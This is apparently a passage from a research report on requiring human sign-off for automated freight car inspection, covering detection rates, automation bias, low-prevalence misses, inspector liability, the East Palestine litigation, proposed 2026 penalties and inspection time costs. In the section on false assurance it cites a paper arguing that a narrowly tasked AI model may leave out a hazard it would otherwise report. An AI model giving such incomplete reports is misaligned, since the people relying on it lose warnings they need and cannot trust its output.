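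In 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) published guidance on testing track inspection technology against "ground truth", meaning the actual condition of the track. The agency acknowledges that ground truth is often difficult to obtain. Small samples also make the measured detection rate uncertain. If a portal detects 27 of 30 known cracks, its measured rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 73 to 98 percent. FRA suggests grouping flaws of similar size and combining repeat inspections to get more data. Repeat inspections help less than they seem to, as the 2008 test of ladders and handholds showed.

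Auditing a sample of trains can provide a fair estimate of the machine's detection rate even if the auditors miss some defects. If carmen who normally find 70 percent of defects inspect some trains without seeing the alerts, the estimate is the share of their finds that the machine also found. This works only if the carmen and the machine miss defects for unrelated reasons. If dirt hides the same cracks from both, those cracks are never counted and the estimate is too high.

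A railroad needs both kinds of check. A system with a validated detection rate of 90 percent misses one defect in ten, and validation doesn't show which cars have the missed defects. The rate may also become inaccurate if the railroad updates the software or a lens gets dirty.

### An illustrative train

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the carmen's count of 90 inspection points on each side of a car. At that count, a 150-car train has 27,000 points. Suppose that five of them have defects, and that the machine finds 90 percent of defects and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of sound points. On average, it will produce 4.5 true alerts and 27 false ones per train, and miss about 50 defects per 100 trains.

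| What people do with the results | Defects left on the average train |
|---|---|
| Act on every alert without reviewing any | 0.5 |
| Review the alerts, but wrongly dismiss 20 percent of the true ones | 1.4 |
| Act on every alert; an inspector who trusts the machine finds 20 percent of its misses | 0.4 |
| Act on every alert; an independent inspector finds 70 percent of its misses | 0.15 |

Reviewing alerts cannot catch any defects the machine missed. A perfect reviewer leaves the same half a defect undetected as no reviewer, and an imperfect one leaves more. The reviewer helps by discarding the 27 false alarms, which the railroad would otherwise have to investigate.

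The 20 percent figure for wrongly dismissed alerts has some basis in a rail experiment. Railroads search for cracks inside rails with sensor vehicles, and when one flags a spot, a person tests it with a handheld ultrasonic unit. In *Quantification of the Effectiveness of Handheld Equipment for Ground Verification* (Al-Nazer, Raslear and Welander, 2014), nine operators tested 60 pieces of rail, 29 of them flawed. Each operator found between 17 and 28 of the flaws, or roughly 58 to 97 percent. Two found 23, or 79 percent. An operator with wrongly set equipment found 28 but also reported flaws in 26 of the 31 sound pieces. The sample of operators was small and most of the flaws were artificial. But most operators missed several flaws even though they knew it was a test, had chosen their equipment, and could spend several minutes on each piece.

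Alert review can reduce misses indirectly, because the machine can use a lower threshold if a person screens out the false alerts. If a lower threshold raised the machine's detection rate to 96 percent and the false alerts to 100 per train, the machine would miss 0.2 defects per train instead of 0.5. But the reviewer would have more than three times as many alerts to check and might dismiss more of the true ones.

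A 70 percent detection rate for the independent inspector is fairly generous. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, a study of aircraft engine inspection, collects detection rates from other trades: 52 percent for highway bridges, 68 percent for aircraft fuselages, 75 percent for precision-made parts and 42 percent for aircraft cargo bays. Those rates cover all defects, and the ones a machine has already missed may be harder than average for people to find too.

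Medical imaging, where two readers often examine the same picture, gives some idea of how much the misses overlap. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* reports 24 bleeds on brain scans that software flagged and one radiologist missed. A second radiologist found 16 of them, or two-thirds, which is close to the 70 percent in the example. The result was much worse in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, where the software had marked the right spot in only three of 18 breast cancers missed at screening. Doctors found half of the 18 with a different kind of scan, so some may not have been visible in the original pictures. A railroad would have the same problem with defects that grease or a neighboring part hides from both the camera and the carman.

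### Rare defects

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) report *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) describes a field test on track in Virginia and Texas. At each site, four FRA inspectors rode over the track looking for deteriorated spots by eye, and four experienced editors reviewed a track geometry machine's output for the same track on a screen to remove false alarms. An independent consultant then established the true condition of the track.

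Overall, the visual inspectors and the edited machine data were about equally good at telling bad track from good. The inspectors did better on conditions that needed maintenance, and the edited data did better on dangerous geometry defects. Both were strongly biased toward answering "no defect" and had a high miss rate. The inspectors stayed in their vehicle, though they would normally get out to look at a suspicious spot. FRA suggested that the bias arose because bad spots were rare and because a railroad that dislikes false alarms teaches its people to answer that way.

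People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Daniel Smilek, a cognitive neuroscientist, told a 2022 rail conference that when a target is present only 2 percent of the time, people miss it nearly half the time (Tuzik, 2022, *Understanding the Role of Human Factors in Railway Inspection*).

The best test of this on experts comes from a hospital breast screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the service's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 percent. Both readings used the same images, so faint cancers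 can't explain the higher miss rate in ordinary work.

The effect would differ across the five kinds of check. On the illustrative train, one inspection point in 5,400 is defective, but one alert in seven is true. A reviewer who sees only alerts therefore sees real defects fairly often, while someone who studies every picture almost never does. Carmen are somewhere in between. FRA inspectors found defects on about one car in seven after carmen had looked, so carmen must be used to seeing common defects such as worn brake shoes. Cracked wheels, which are among the most important defects to catch, are rare enough to be unexpected.

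Narrow attention also causes misses. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The experimenters had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical growth, to the last scan, and about 83 percent of the radiologists didn't notice it. A QMI who walks out to confirm an alert about a coupler could overlook a broken handhold for the same reason. Smilek adds that people search less effectively once they have found one obvious defect.

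Stored images let someone look again. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) describes recorded ultrasonic examinations at two plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, in which examiners missed flaws that were "clearly visible" in a later review. Hindsight may explain part of this, because a flaw is easier to see once the reviewer knows there is one. But a railroad that keeps its portal images can check whether a defect was visible in them, which it can't do after a carman's walking inspection.

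### Trust in the machine

The inspector in the example who finds only 20 percent of the machine's misses has automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount other evidence. It can lead people to accept a false alarm or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, though only the second error leaves a defect on the train.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The researchers had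 made up the suggestions and the readers had no real patients, so these results probably overstate the effect at work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people corrected labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra work and when they viewed AI favorably. A reviewer at a railroad desk can accept a clean result with one click, but overturning it may require stopping a train or sending a carman a mile down the yard.

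Other research is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own jobs. In an identification experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the general public. That experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they notice what the AI left out.

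People can be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, published in January 2026, compared second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading had come from the AI. The AI raised more false alarms than the human readers, so much of this advantage probably came from second readers rejecting those false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent when a human did.

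Training seems to help as well. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for visual defects in video games. AI help improved their detection of subtle defects, but their accuracy fell when the AI was wrong. Testers who also had detailed knowledge of what to look for were less affected by its mistakes. Game testing is very different from rail inspection, but the result gives some support to the unions' view that the person checking the machine should be a trained inspector.

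The order of the human and computer checks may be the easiest thing to change. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared people who saw a computer's markings from the start with people who searched first and saw the markings afterward. Searching first reduced misses overall without increasing false alarms. Letting people choose when to see the markings worked less well, because few people chose to look at them.

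This finding counts against Arouca's proposal to send portal images to carmen before a train arrives. Knowing where to look saves time, and on a 150-car train with one flagged car, it may determine whether the carman finds the defect. But the carman also learns that the machine did not flag the other 149 cars. A railroad could get most of the benefits of both the alerts and an independent inspection by having carmen inspect the train first and then check the alerts before releasing it, though this would require some extra walking.

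### Loss of skill

France and colleagues noticed that track inspectors verify a machine's alerts well partly because they spend most of their time doing ordinary inspections. If inspectors only verified alerts, they argue, experienced inspectors would lose some of their skill and new ones might never acquire enough. Their study was a hazard analysis based on interviews and visits at three passenger railroads, so they identified this risk but did not measure it.

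*Augmentation or erosion?* also covers a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found growths in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, and the patients or workload could have changed between them. Still, a drop of six percentage points is large enough to worry a railroad that plans to rely on its carmen when a portal fails.

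France and colleagues suggest regular refresher training and keeping inspectors engaged in visual inspections. Sample audits would also keep carmen in practice. If they fully inspected one train in ten without seeing the machine's alerts, their findings would give the railroad the data it needs to validate the machine.

### Whether a sign-off rule gives false assurance

Critics of human-oversight rules object that a signature can make an inspection look safer than it is. A record signed by a QMI suggests a qualified person found the car sound. If the QMI only confirmed alerts, nobody examined the parts the machine didn't flag. The railroad or FRA may also have dropped an older safeguard because it assumed a human was checking. The signer may also be blamed for defects the machine missed.

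*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) similarly argues that a newer AI model given a narrow task may leave out a hazard it would otherwise have reported, and that automation bias then makes the person relying on the model unlikely to notice. The paper bases its claim about automation bias on earlier research. A rail equivalent would be software that examines couplers but doesn't report a chain dragging beneath one.

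The objection succeeds against a rule that lets QMIs check only alerts, as the arithmetic for the illustrative train shows. A better rule would make the objection much weaker, but it would have to give QMIs several things that section 13 didn't mention.

A meaningful human check requires, among other things, enough time to look. At 44 seconds per car, the average for unwatched inspections in FRA's time study, a signature can't mean much. But more time alone may not stop people from missing rare defects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven attempted remedies, and forcing people to search more slowly was one of those that failed. More time is still worth allowing because it would let a carman reach all the inspection points, but it wouldn't make the carman any more likely to expect a cracked wheel.

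The QMI also needs access to the car. A reviewer in an office can't pull on a ladder rung to check whether it is loose, or watch a piston move. France and colleagues found a similar drawback in track inspection, where analysts who study the data afterward miss what an operator on board feels in the ride and sees out of the window. If a QMI works from pictures, the record should show this, so that nobody later mistakes the review for an inspection at the car.

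A QMI's authority to stop the train matters because finding a defect is no use if the QMI is then overruled. France and colleagues recommend that railroads decide in advance how to settle disagreements about a defect's severity. They consider it safest to follow whichever of two experienced inspectors thinks the defect is worse. A sign-off rule could apply the same principle when a QMI disagrees with a machine or a yard manager.

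Railroads would then have to measure how well the check works. A useful record would show who reviewed each alert, what they looked at, when they finished and what they did about it, much like the log that France and colleagues propose for track. A railroad could use this record to count how often a dismissed alert later proved real. It still couldn't count the defects that neither the machine nor the QMI reported, and the false-assurance objection is about those defects.

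A railroad could estimate what share of defects its reviewers catch by seeding test cases, as Evans and colleagues did in the hospital. It would mix old photographs of real cracked wheels into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer caught. If reviewers caught 35 of 50, their true rate would probably lie between about 57 and 83 percent, a rough but useful estimate. This tests only the reviewer, so to test the software as well, the railroad would have to send a car with a known defect past the cameras, as Canadian researchers did with wire and silicone. Testing carmen in the yard would be hardest, because someone would have to fit a bad part to a car and be sure to remove it before the train left.

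Seeded tests are better at measuring misses than at preventing them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a set of experiments from January 2026 on inserted test targets, describes the effect as "particularly stubborn". Of the seven remedies in the earlier review, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each picture. A railroad that can afford only one of these two methods would therefore probably catch more defects with a second independent inspector, but without some seeded tests it wouldn't know how many defects both inspectors still missed.

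Carmen might reasonably suspect that managers would use their scores to punish them. Randall Jamieson, a consultant who spoke at the same rail conference as Smilek, said that railroads typically suspend or fire people for lapses of attention, which does nothing about the cause. Punishment could also spoil the test, because an inspector who expects it for every missed seed has a good reason to flag anything doubtful. The score would rise, but more sound cars would sit in the yard waiting for repair.

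## Who answers for a missed defect?

The railroad answers for most missed defects. It can owe a federal penalty even if nobody noticed the defect, and it usually pays the damages after an accident. An inspector who signs in good faith and misses a crack has committed no federal crime, but could still be fired for it. Courts settled much of this law long ago, but they don't appear to have decided whether a picture that nobody looked at gives a railroad legal notice of the defect it shows.

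### Four kinds of responsibility

Federal law separates civil penalties on the railroad, sanctions on individuals, criminal liability for false records, and damages.

| Responsibility | Statute | Mental state required | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty on the railroad | 49 U.S.C. 21301 and 21302 | None; gross negligence or a pattern of violations for the highest penalties | $1,114 to $36,439 per violation; up to $145,754 at the highest level |
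| Civil penalty on an individual | The same sections, limited by 21304 | Willfulness | Same range |
| Disqualification of an individual | 49 U.S.C. 20111 | A violation showing unfitness for safety-sensitive work | A ban for a set time or until the person meets set conditions |
| Criminal liability for a false record | 49 U.S.C. 21311 | Knowledge and willfulness | For an individual, up to two years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
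| Damages to a railroad worker | Federal Employers' Liability Act (FELA), 45 U.S.C. 51 | Negligence, with exceptions for some equipment | The worker's losses, with no federal cap |
| Damages to the public | State law, limited by 49 U.S.C. 20106 | Usually negligence | Depends on the state |

An inflation adjustment in December 2024 set the civil penalty amounts. Each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. The highest penalty level also requires that the violation caused a death or injury, or created an imminent hazard of one.

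FRA treats an act as willful if the person did it intentionally and either knew the law or recklessly disregarded it, so carelessness is not enough. The disqualification statute doesn't mention willfulness, so FRA could in principle ban an inspector for a careless violation, but it would have to offer a hearing first.

The criminal statute covers only records that federal rules require. Freight car inspections require none, so a carman who falsely tells a supervisor that a car passed has not falsified a required record. A sign-off rule for freight cars would create such a record, and with it a new way for an inspector to commit a crime. (Prosecutors can also use the general law against false statements in federal matters, which carries up to five years in prison.)

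### Liability without fault

For some equipment, an injured worker doesn't have to prove that the railroad was careless. The safety appliance laws require working couplers, ladders, handholds, hand brakes and train brakes on cars in use. The Supreme Court has treated this duty as absolute since *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Taylor* (1908). In *O'Donnell v. Elgin, Joliet & Eastern Railway* (1949), the Court held that a coupler's failure was itself a violation, however carefully the railroad had maintained the coupler.

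The Locomotive Inspection Act similarly allows a railroad to use a locomotive only if it and its parts are in proper condition and safe to operate without unnecessary danger of injury. A worker injured because a railroad violated this requirement can recover through FELA without proving negligence. For both kinds of equipment, a signed record of a careful inspection is no defense to the worker's claim.

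People outside the railroad have a harder time recovering damages than its employees do. The Supreme Court held in *Crane v. Cedar Rapids & Iowa City Railway* (1969) that non-employees must sue under state law, which may reduce or bar their claim if they were careless themselves.

In guidance to its inspectors, FRA describes Part 215's penalty provision, section 215.7, as strict liability, or liability without fault. But it tells them to weigh seven factors before recommending a penalty, including the seriousness of the defect and the railroad's record. The track rules, by contrast, impose duties on a track owner who "knows or has notice" of a defect.

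Knowledge of a defect still matters under part 215. It can make a violation willful, which usually means a higher penalty, and it can help a plaintiff prove negligence. It can also help the railroad, because section 215.9 lets a defective car move for repair if a designated inspector first determines that the move is safe, sets any restrictions, and has the car tagged. A railroad that doesn't know about a cracked wheel can't use this exception, so it can't lawfully move the car.

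### Does a picture or an alert give the railroad notice?

A railroad has actual notice of a defect if a responsible employee knows about it, and constructive notice if it would have known with reasonable care. Either can support a FELA claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Gallick v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1963) that negligence under that law requires a foreseeable risk of harm. Applying these principles to portal data is mostly inference.

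An alert that a reviewer read but did not act on would probably give the railroad actual notice of a possible defect, because the law ordinarily attributes to a company what its employees learn in their jobs. A good reason for dismissing the alert, such as a clearer picture from another camera, would help show that the railroad acted reasonably, but the railroad could hardly claim it had no warning. If the alert reached an unstaffed desk, the argument for constructive notice would still be strong, since the railroad built the system to deliver such warnings.

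Fault is much harder to decide when the railroad had a stored picture of the defect but the software produced no alert. An injured worker would argue that the railroad took the picture to find cracks and that anyone who looked would have seen this one. The railroad would reply that its cameras take 1,000 pictures of each car and that reasonable care can't mean studying all of them. That reply seems right if the software was well tested and carmen were still inspecting the cars. It would be weaker if the railroad knew its software often missed such cracks, or had cut manual inspections because it had the cameras.

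Even if the picture doesn't prove notice, it can prove that the wheel was cracked before the train left. Without it, the railroad might argue that the wheel cracked during the trip. Archived pictures can also clear a railroad by showing that the part was sound.

This gives railroads reasons both to keep and to delete their pictures. A railroad may generally delete old files in the ordinary course of business, but once it expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. Federal rules on risk reduction programs keep some safety information out of damages suits if the railroad collected it *solely* for such a program. Ordinary portal pictures probably don't qualify, because railroads use them to decide which cars to repair. The results of seeded tests might qualify, which would give railroads less reason to avoid testing their reviewers.

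### A cracked wheel that nobody flagged

Suppose a portal photographs a crack in a freight car's wheel and the software raises no alert. A qualified mechanical inspector (QMI) signs for the inspection, as a new law requires. The wheel breaks 200 miles later, the train derails, the conductor is hurt, and a chemical spill forces residents out of their homes.

FRA could penalize the railroad without proving that anyone was careless, because part 215 prohibits using a car with a cracked wheel. The maximum penalty would be $36,439 per violation unless FRA could show gross negligence or a pattern of violations.

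The conductor would sue under FELA and need to show only that the railroad's negligence played some part in the injury, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *CSX Transportation v. McBride* (2011). The violation of part 215 would help the conductor's case and prevent the railroad from reducing the award because of the conductor's own carelessness. If the cracked part were a coupler and it failed, the conductor could probably rely on the safety appliance laws instead of proving negligence.

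The residents would sue under state law, and the railroad would probably raise federal preemption, the principle that federal law can displace state law. Judge Benita Pearson (2024) explained in *In re: East Palestine Train Derailment* that a state generally may not impose stricter rail safety requirements on a subject that FRA's rules already cover. But, she noted, Congress clarified in 2007 that people may still seek damages under state law if a company failed to follow a federal standard of care, or a plan or rule that federal regulations required it to create.

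The residents' safest claim would therefore be that the railroad used a car with a cracked wheel, contrary to part 215. But Pearson notes that Ohio courts may treat the violation of an administrative rule as only evidence of negligence, so a jury could still decide that the railroad had been careful.

A claim that the railroad should have set a lower alert threshold would be less certain. No FRA rule sets thresholds for portals, which suggests the claim could proceed, but the railroad would answer that part 215 already covers freight car inspection. The residents also couldn't easily rely on the railroad's own portal procedures, because no regulation required it to write them.

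**The inspector.** The QMI would owe no civil penalty for an honest mistake. Criminal liability would depend on the record's wording and what the QMI knew. A QMI who had only looked at an empty list of alerts could truthfully write "I reviewed the alerts and found none outstanding", but could face prosecution for writing "I inspected this car" while knowing it was false. This is another reason for the record to describe the check the QMI actually did.

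The residents might be able to sue the QMI personally under state law. They would have little reason to, because an employer is ordinarily liable for its employees' negligence at work and a railroad has far more money than an inspector does.

A railroad that wrote its own software, as Norfolk Southern did, may have no outside supplier to share the blame. If there is an outside supplier, FELA wouldn't apply to it because it isn't the conductor's employer. The conductor or the residents could try suing it under state law for negligence or a defective product, but whether software counts as a "product" is unsettled in many states. The railroad would look first to its contract with the supplier, which might limit what the supplier owes.

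FRA might also have a claim against the supplier. Section 215.7 applies to any person who violates part 215 or causes a violation, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited acts* (2002) included among them contractors providing "goods or services to a railroad", though FRA has since reworded the section. FRA would have to argue that software that failed to flag a crack *caused* the railroad to use the car, and that argument seems weak if the railroad had its own duty to inspect.

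If the missed defect was on a locomotive, the supplier might also argue that federal law preempts the claim. In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the Locomotive Inspection Act preempts state-law claims over the design of locomotive parts, even against their manufacturers. This defense would probably fail because a trackside camera isn't part of a locomotive, but *Kurns* didn't involve inspection software.

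Railroads often haul cars owned by leasing companies or shippers. The owner might share the blame for a missed defect if it had ignored earlier reports of damage or skipped maintenance that federal rules required. According to Pearson, the industry's interchange rules make the owner responsible for repairs due to ordinary wear, even while someone else is using the car. Railroads have separate inspection duties, and if the crack was new, the owner would have a good argument that only the railroad had a chance to find it.

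### Who paid for East Palestine

Norfolk Southern tried twice to make other companies share its costs from the 2023 derailment, but it recovered only an undisclosed settlement from one of them.

Norfolk Southern first tried to make other companies share the cost of the East Palestine cleanup, which was more than $1 billion. After the federal government and Ohio sued the railroad, its *Third-Party Complaint with Jury Demand* (2023) brought seven car owners and shippers into the case. The railroad pointed out that federal law requires it, as a common carrier, to accept cars like theirs. Judge John Adams dismissed the claims against them in March 2024. Vedder Price's *East Palestine Derailment Lawsuits Highlight the Limits of Lessor Liability* explains that federal cleanup law treats a carrier that has accepted a hazardous substance for transport as the "owner or operator" responsible for a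 release. Adams also found that the railroad hadn't shown that anything the other companies could control had caused the derailment, according to Transport Topics' *Norfolk Southern Alone Should Pay for Cleanup, Judge Says*.

Norfolk Southern's second attempt concerned the $600 million it agreed in April 2024 to pay residents and businesses. The railroad blamed GATX, a leasing company whose subsidiary General American owned the car with the failed bearing. It alleged that the car sat still for 565 days until August 2018 and for another 206 days until May 2019. The bearing maker's manual called for moving a stationary car by one car length every six months to spread the grease.

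Pearson let the negligence claims against the car owners proceed because Norfolk Southern had alleged breaches of federal rules. At that stage she had to assume the allegations were true, so her ruling did not establish that GATX had done anything wrong. In February 2025 she found that disputed facts remained, according to Law360's *Judge Rules That Genuine Issues Of Fact Exist In Ohio Train* (2025), and the case went to trial.

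At the trial, Norfolk Southern argued that GATX should have taken better care of the car after floodwater from Hurricane Harvey surrounded it (Funk, 2025, *Norfolk Southern alone should pay for $600 million settlement*). GATX replied that it had followed the rules, and that the railroad should have spotted any damage, repaired it and sent GATX the bill. In April 2025 the jury decided that GATX owed nothing.

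OxyVinyls, which made the vinyl chloride on the train, had settled with Norfolk Southern the week before. The Herald-Star's *Norfolk Southern must pay $600 million* (2025) reported that the jury assigned OxyVinyls no share either. Both can be true if the jury still had to consider OxyVinyls' share after it settled.

Vedder Price, a law firm advising car owners, says the two cases show the limits of claims against "passive" owners. That is fair for the cleanup law, but the jury's verdict shows only that one owner persuaded one jury, and other owners could still lose on different facts. GATX's winning argument is also a little uncomfortable, because the railroad ended up paying for a defect in a sealed bearing that its carmen would probably not have seen.

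The verdict didn't create a rule on notice. The railroad settled with the residents, so they didn't go to trial over whether its Atlanta desk should have stopped the train after the high bearing reading before the final alarm.

The settlement survived a challenge by objectors. The Sixth Circuit rejected it in November 2025, noting that the delay had hurt 55,000 claimants (Kim, *6th Circ. Scraps Objections To $600M Train Derailment Deal*, 2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Riggall, *Justices Pass On Challenge To $600M Norfolk Southern Deal*, 2026). Ohio was still pursuing the railroad over pollution, and in October 2025 it asked the court to hold the railroad strictly liable (Mealey's, *Ohio Says Norfolk Southern Is Strictly Liable For Train Derailment Injuries*, 2025). If the court agreed, Ohio wouldn't have to prove that anyone should have caught the bearing.

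The $600 million is more than 4,000 times the highest federal penalty for a single violation. The threat of lawsuits therefore probably gives a large railroad a much stronger reason to find dangerous defects than the threat of FRA penalties does. It gives the railroad less reason to fix bent ladders and other defects that rarely cause a disaster.

### Would a signature shift the blame to the inspector?

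A sign-off rule could make carmen responsible for software they didn't choose, thresholds somebody else set and inspections the yard didn't give them enough time to do. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Reece Murtagh, an official of the machinists' union, says its members face daily pressure to rush inspections or let trains leave with known defects.

The railroad gains little in a damages suit by blaming the signer. Under FELA, a QMI's negligence counts as the railroad's own, so telling a jury that the inspector was careless would help the injured conductor's case. The railroad might still benefit from presenting the miss as one person's error rather than the result of a policy of rushing inspections, because a reckless policy could lead to punitive damages under state law or a higher FRA penalty.

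The inspector's main risk is discipline by the railroad, which can punish carelessness that FRA could never penalize. A signature makes it easy to decide whom to discipline. Union contracts usually provide a hearing, but the railroad conducts it.

Whistleblower law protects inspectors who speak up *before* the train leaves. Under 49 U.S.C. 20109, a railroad may not punish an employee for reporting a hazard in good faith or refusing to violate a federal safety rule. The statute also protects an inspector who refuses to authorize the use of equipment, on these conditions:

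- The inspector acts in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
- A reasonable person would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury, with too little time to remove it without the refusal.
- Where possible, the inspector has told the railroad about the hazard and the intention to refuse.

These conditions suit a carman who has found a cracked wheel and won't release the car much better than one who has had 44 seconds per car and doesn't know whether any wheel is cracked. The second carman could better argue that signing for an unfinished inspection would falsify a federal record, so refusing to sign was refusing to break the law. This seems a sound reading of the statute, but it would depend on the record's wording. If the form required only a review of alerts, signing it after a hurried walk might not be false.

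An employee who wins a retaliation case can get the job back, with back pay, compensation and up to $250,000 in punitive damages. In 2022 the Tenth Circuit upheld a jury award of more than $1 million to Brandon Fresquez, a BNSF track worker fired after a dispute with a supervisor over track defects. The Supreme Court made such cases easier to win in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), which held that a whistleblower under a financial law with the same burden of proof need not show that the employer intended to retaliate. But the employee must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and a case can take years, so a carman who needs the income may reasonably prefer to sign.

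Under Section 21304, an individual who follows a supervisor's direct order after protesting to that supervisor has not committed a willful violation, and may document the protest. A carman ordered to release a doubtful car could therefore object in writing, release it, and avoid a civil penalty. The section doesn't extend this protection to the criminal law on false records, so a protest may not make it safe to sign something untrue.

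None of these laws protects an inspector who had too little time, signed anyway and honestly missed the crack. The audits for coerced signatures in the Railway Safety Act of 2026 might expose the pressure to sign, but they wouldn't stop the railroad from disciplining the inspector. The bill's ban on limiting inspection time would help more, because an inspector who refused to be hurried could argue that the railroad was breaking a federal safety law and that the refusal was protected.

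### The penalties proposed in 2026

The sponsors of the Railway Safety Act of 2026 say it would raise civil penalties "from $100,000 to $10 million". The $100,000 figure leaves out inflation adjustments, and under the Senate bill, S. 3903, a penalty could reach $10 million only if FRA doubled the $5 million maximum for the most harmful violations. The table compares the bill with current law and with Representative Sykes's 2025 draft, as printed by the U.S. Congress.

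| Penalty per violation | Amounts set in December 2024 | S. 3903 | Sykes draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $1,114 | $5,000 | No change |
| Ordinary maximum | $36,439 | $1 million | $250,000, or 0.5% of annual income if greater |
| Maximum for the most serious violations | $145,754 | $5 million, which FRA may double | $1 million, or 1% of annual income if greater |

S. 3903 would set lower limits for small businesses, with an ordinary maximum of $200,000. The Sykes draft could be far harsher on a large railroad. One with an annual operating income of $4 billion would face maximum penalties of $20 million and $40 million.

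FRA can now exceed the ordinary maximum penalty only for gross negligence or a pattern of violations. Under S. 3903, it could do so for any violation that caused a death, a severe injury, an imminent hazard or substantial destruction of property. It could double the penalty for repeated violations or conscious disregard of the consequences. In the cracked wheel example, an honest miss could cost the railroad up to $5 million per violation, about 137 times the present ordinary maximum.

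The bill would require railroads to submit plans that match alerts to safety actions, and FRA could penalize a railroad just for failing to take the action in its approved plan. This would largely settle the question of notice for alerts, at least in FRA's own cases. It could also help injured residents, because they could rely on a plan required by federal regulation in a state lawsuit. But residents who wanted a stricter threshold than a federal rule's would probably face a stronger preemption defense than they do now. The bill would not resolve the uncertainty about pictures that triggered no alert.

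The higher penalties could also apply to inspectors. S. 3903 keeps the rule that FRA may penalize an individual only for a willful violation, but it sets no separate maximum for individuals. A carman who willfully broke a safety rule could in theory face a $1 million penalty, five times the ordinary maximum for a small railroad. FRA would be very unlikely to demand that much from a worker, but the bill would require at least $5,000. Congress could add a lower range for individuals, as already proposed for small businesses.

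## What does human sign-off cost in time and train movement?

Signing an inspection record takes a few seconds, but the inspection itself can delay a train for hours. In the example below, giving inspectors three minutes per car instead of one adds about $360 in labor for a 150-car train and can keep it in the yard for another two and a half hours. Railroads and their allies have warned that the Railway Safety Act would cost billions of dollars, but those figures are mostly for trackside sensors and include no estimate for inspections.

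### Where a train waits

A train may first have to wait for an inspector, who could be busy with another train or driving in from a different yard. Workers then put up a blue signal, which prohibits anyone from moving the equipment while they are beside it. Carmen usually inspect the cars and test the brakes on the same walk. If they find a defect, they repair the car where it stands or have a crew remove it from the train.

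FRA's time study excludes repairs, the removal of defective cars and blue-signal procedures from its averages, so FRA advised railroads to treat the averages as minimums.

The last wait is for departure. Some railroads decide when to call the train crew by multiplying a standard inspection time per car by the number of cars. In mid-2024 Norfolk Southern's standard was 90 seconds per car, or 3 hours 45 minutes for 150 cars. The limit of one minute per car it announced that November would cut this to 2 hours 30 minutes. If the inspection takes longer than planned, the railroad pays a crew to wait. Federal law generally limits that crew to 12 hours on duty, so waiting also leaves less time to run the train.

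On a single-track line, a train that misses its departure slot may have to wait for oncoming traffic. A 20-minute overrun can therefore delay the train by several hours, or not at all if the line ahead was already blocked.

### An example with 150 cars

An inspector-hour is one hour of one inspector's work. Several inspectors can work at once, so a train's delay may be much shorter than the inspector-hours it needs. The table assumes carmen divide the work evenly, with two walking one side each, or four starting in pairs from opposite ends.

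| Time per car | Inspector-hours | Wait with two carmen | Wait with four carmen | Labor cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.25 | 38 minutes | 19 minutes | $90 |
| 1 minute | 2.5 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 38 minutes | $180 |
| 3 minutes | 7.5 | 3 hours 45 minutes | 1 hour 53 minutes | $540 |

The labor cost is based on $72 an hour, the rate the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) used for railroads' professional and administrative staff in its 2020 brake rule. FRA adds 75 percent to wages for overhead. A carman's rate would differ somewhat.

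Doubling the number of carmen halves the wait without adding inspector-hours. But the railroad needs all four carmen at the same time and must pay them for the rest of the shift whether or not another train arrives. This is probably why railroads worry more about a longer inspection than one would expect from the extra $360.

The 30-second inspection takes barely longer than the walk itself. If the cars are 60 feet long, the train is 1.7 miles long, and a carman covering both sides alone at three miles per hour would spend about 68 of the 75 minutes walking.

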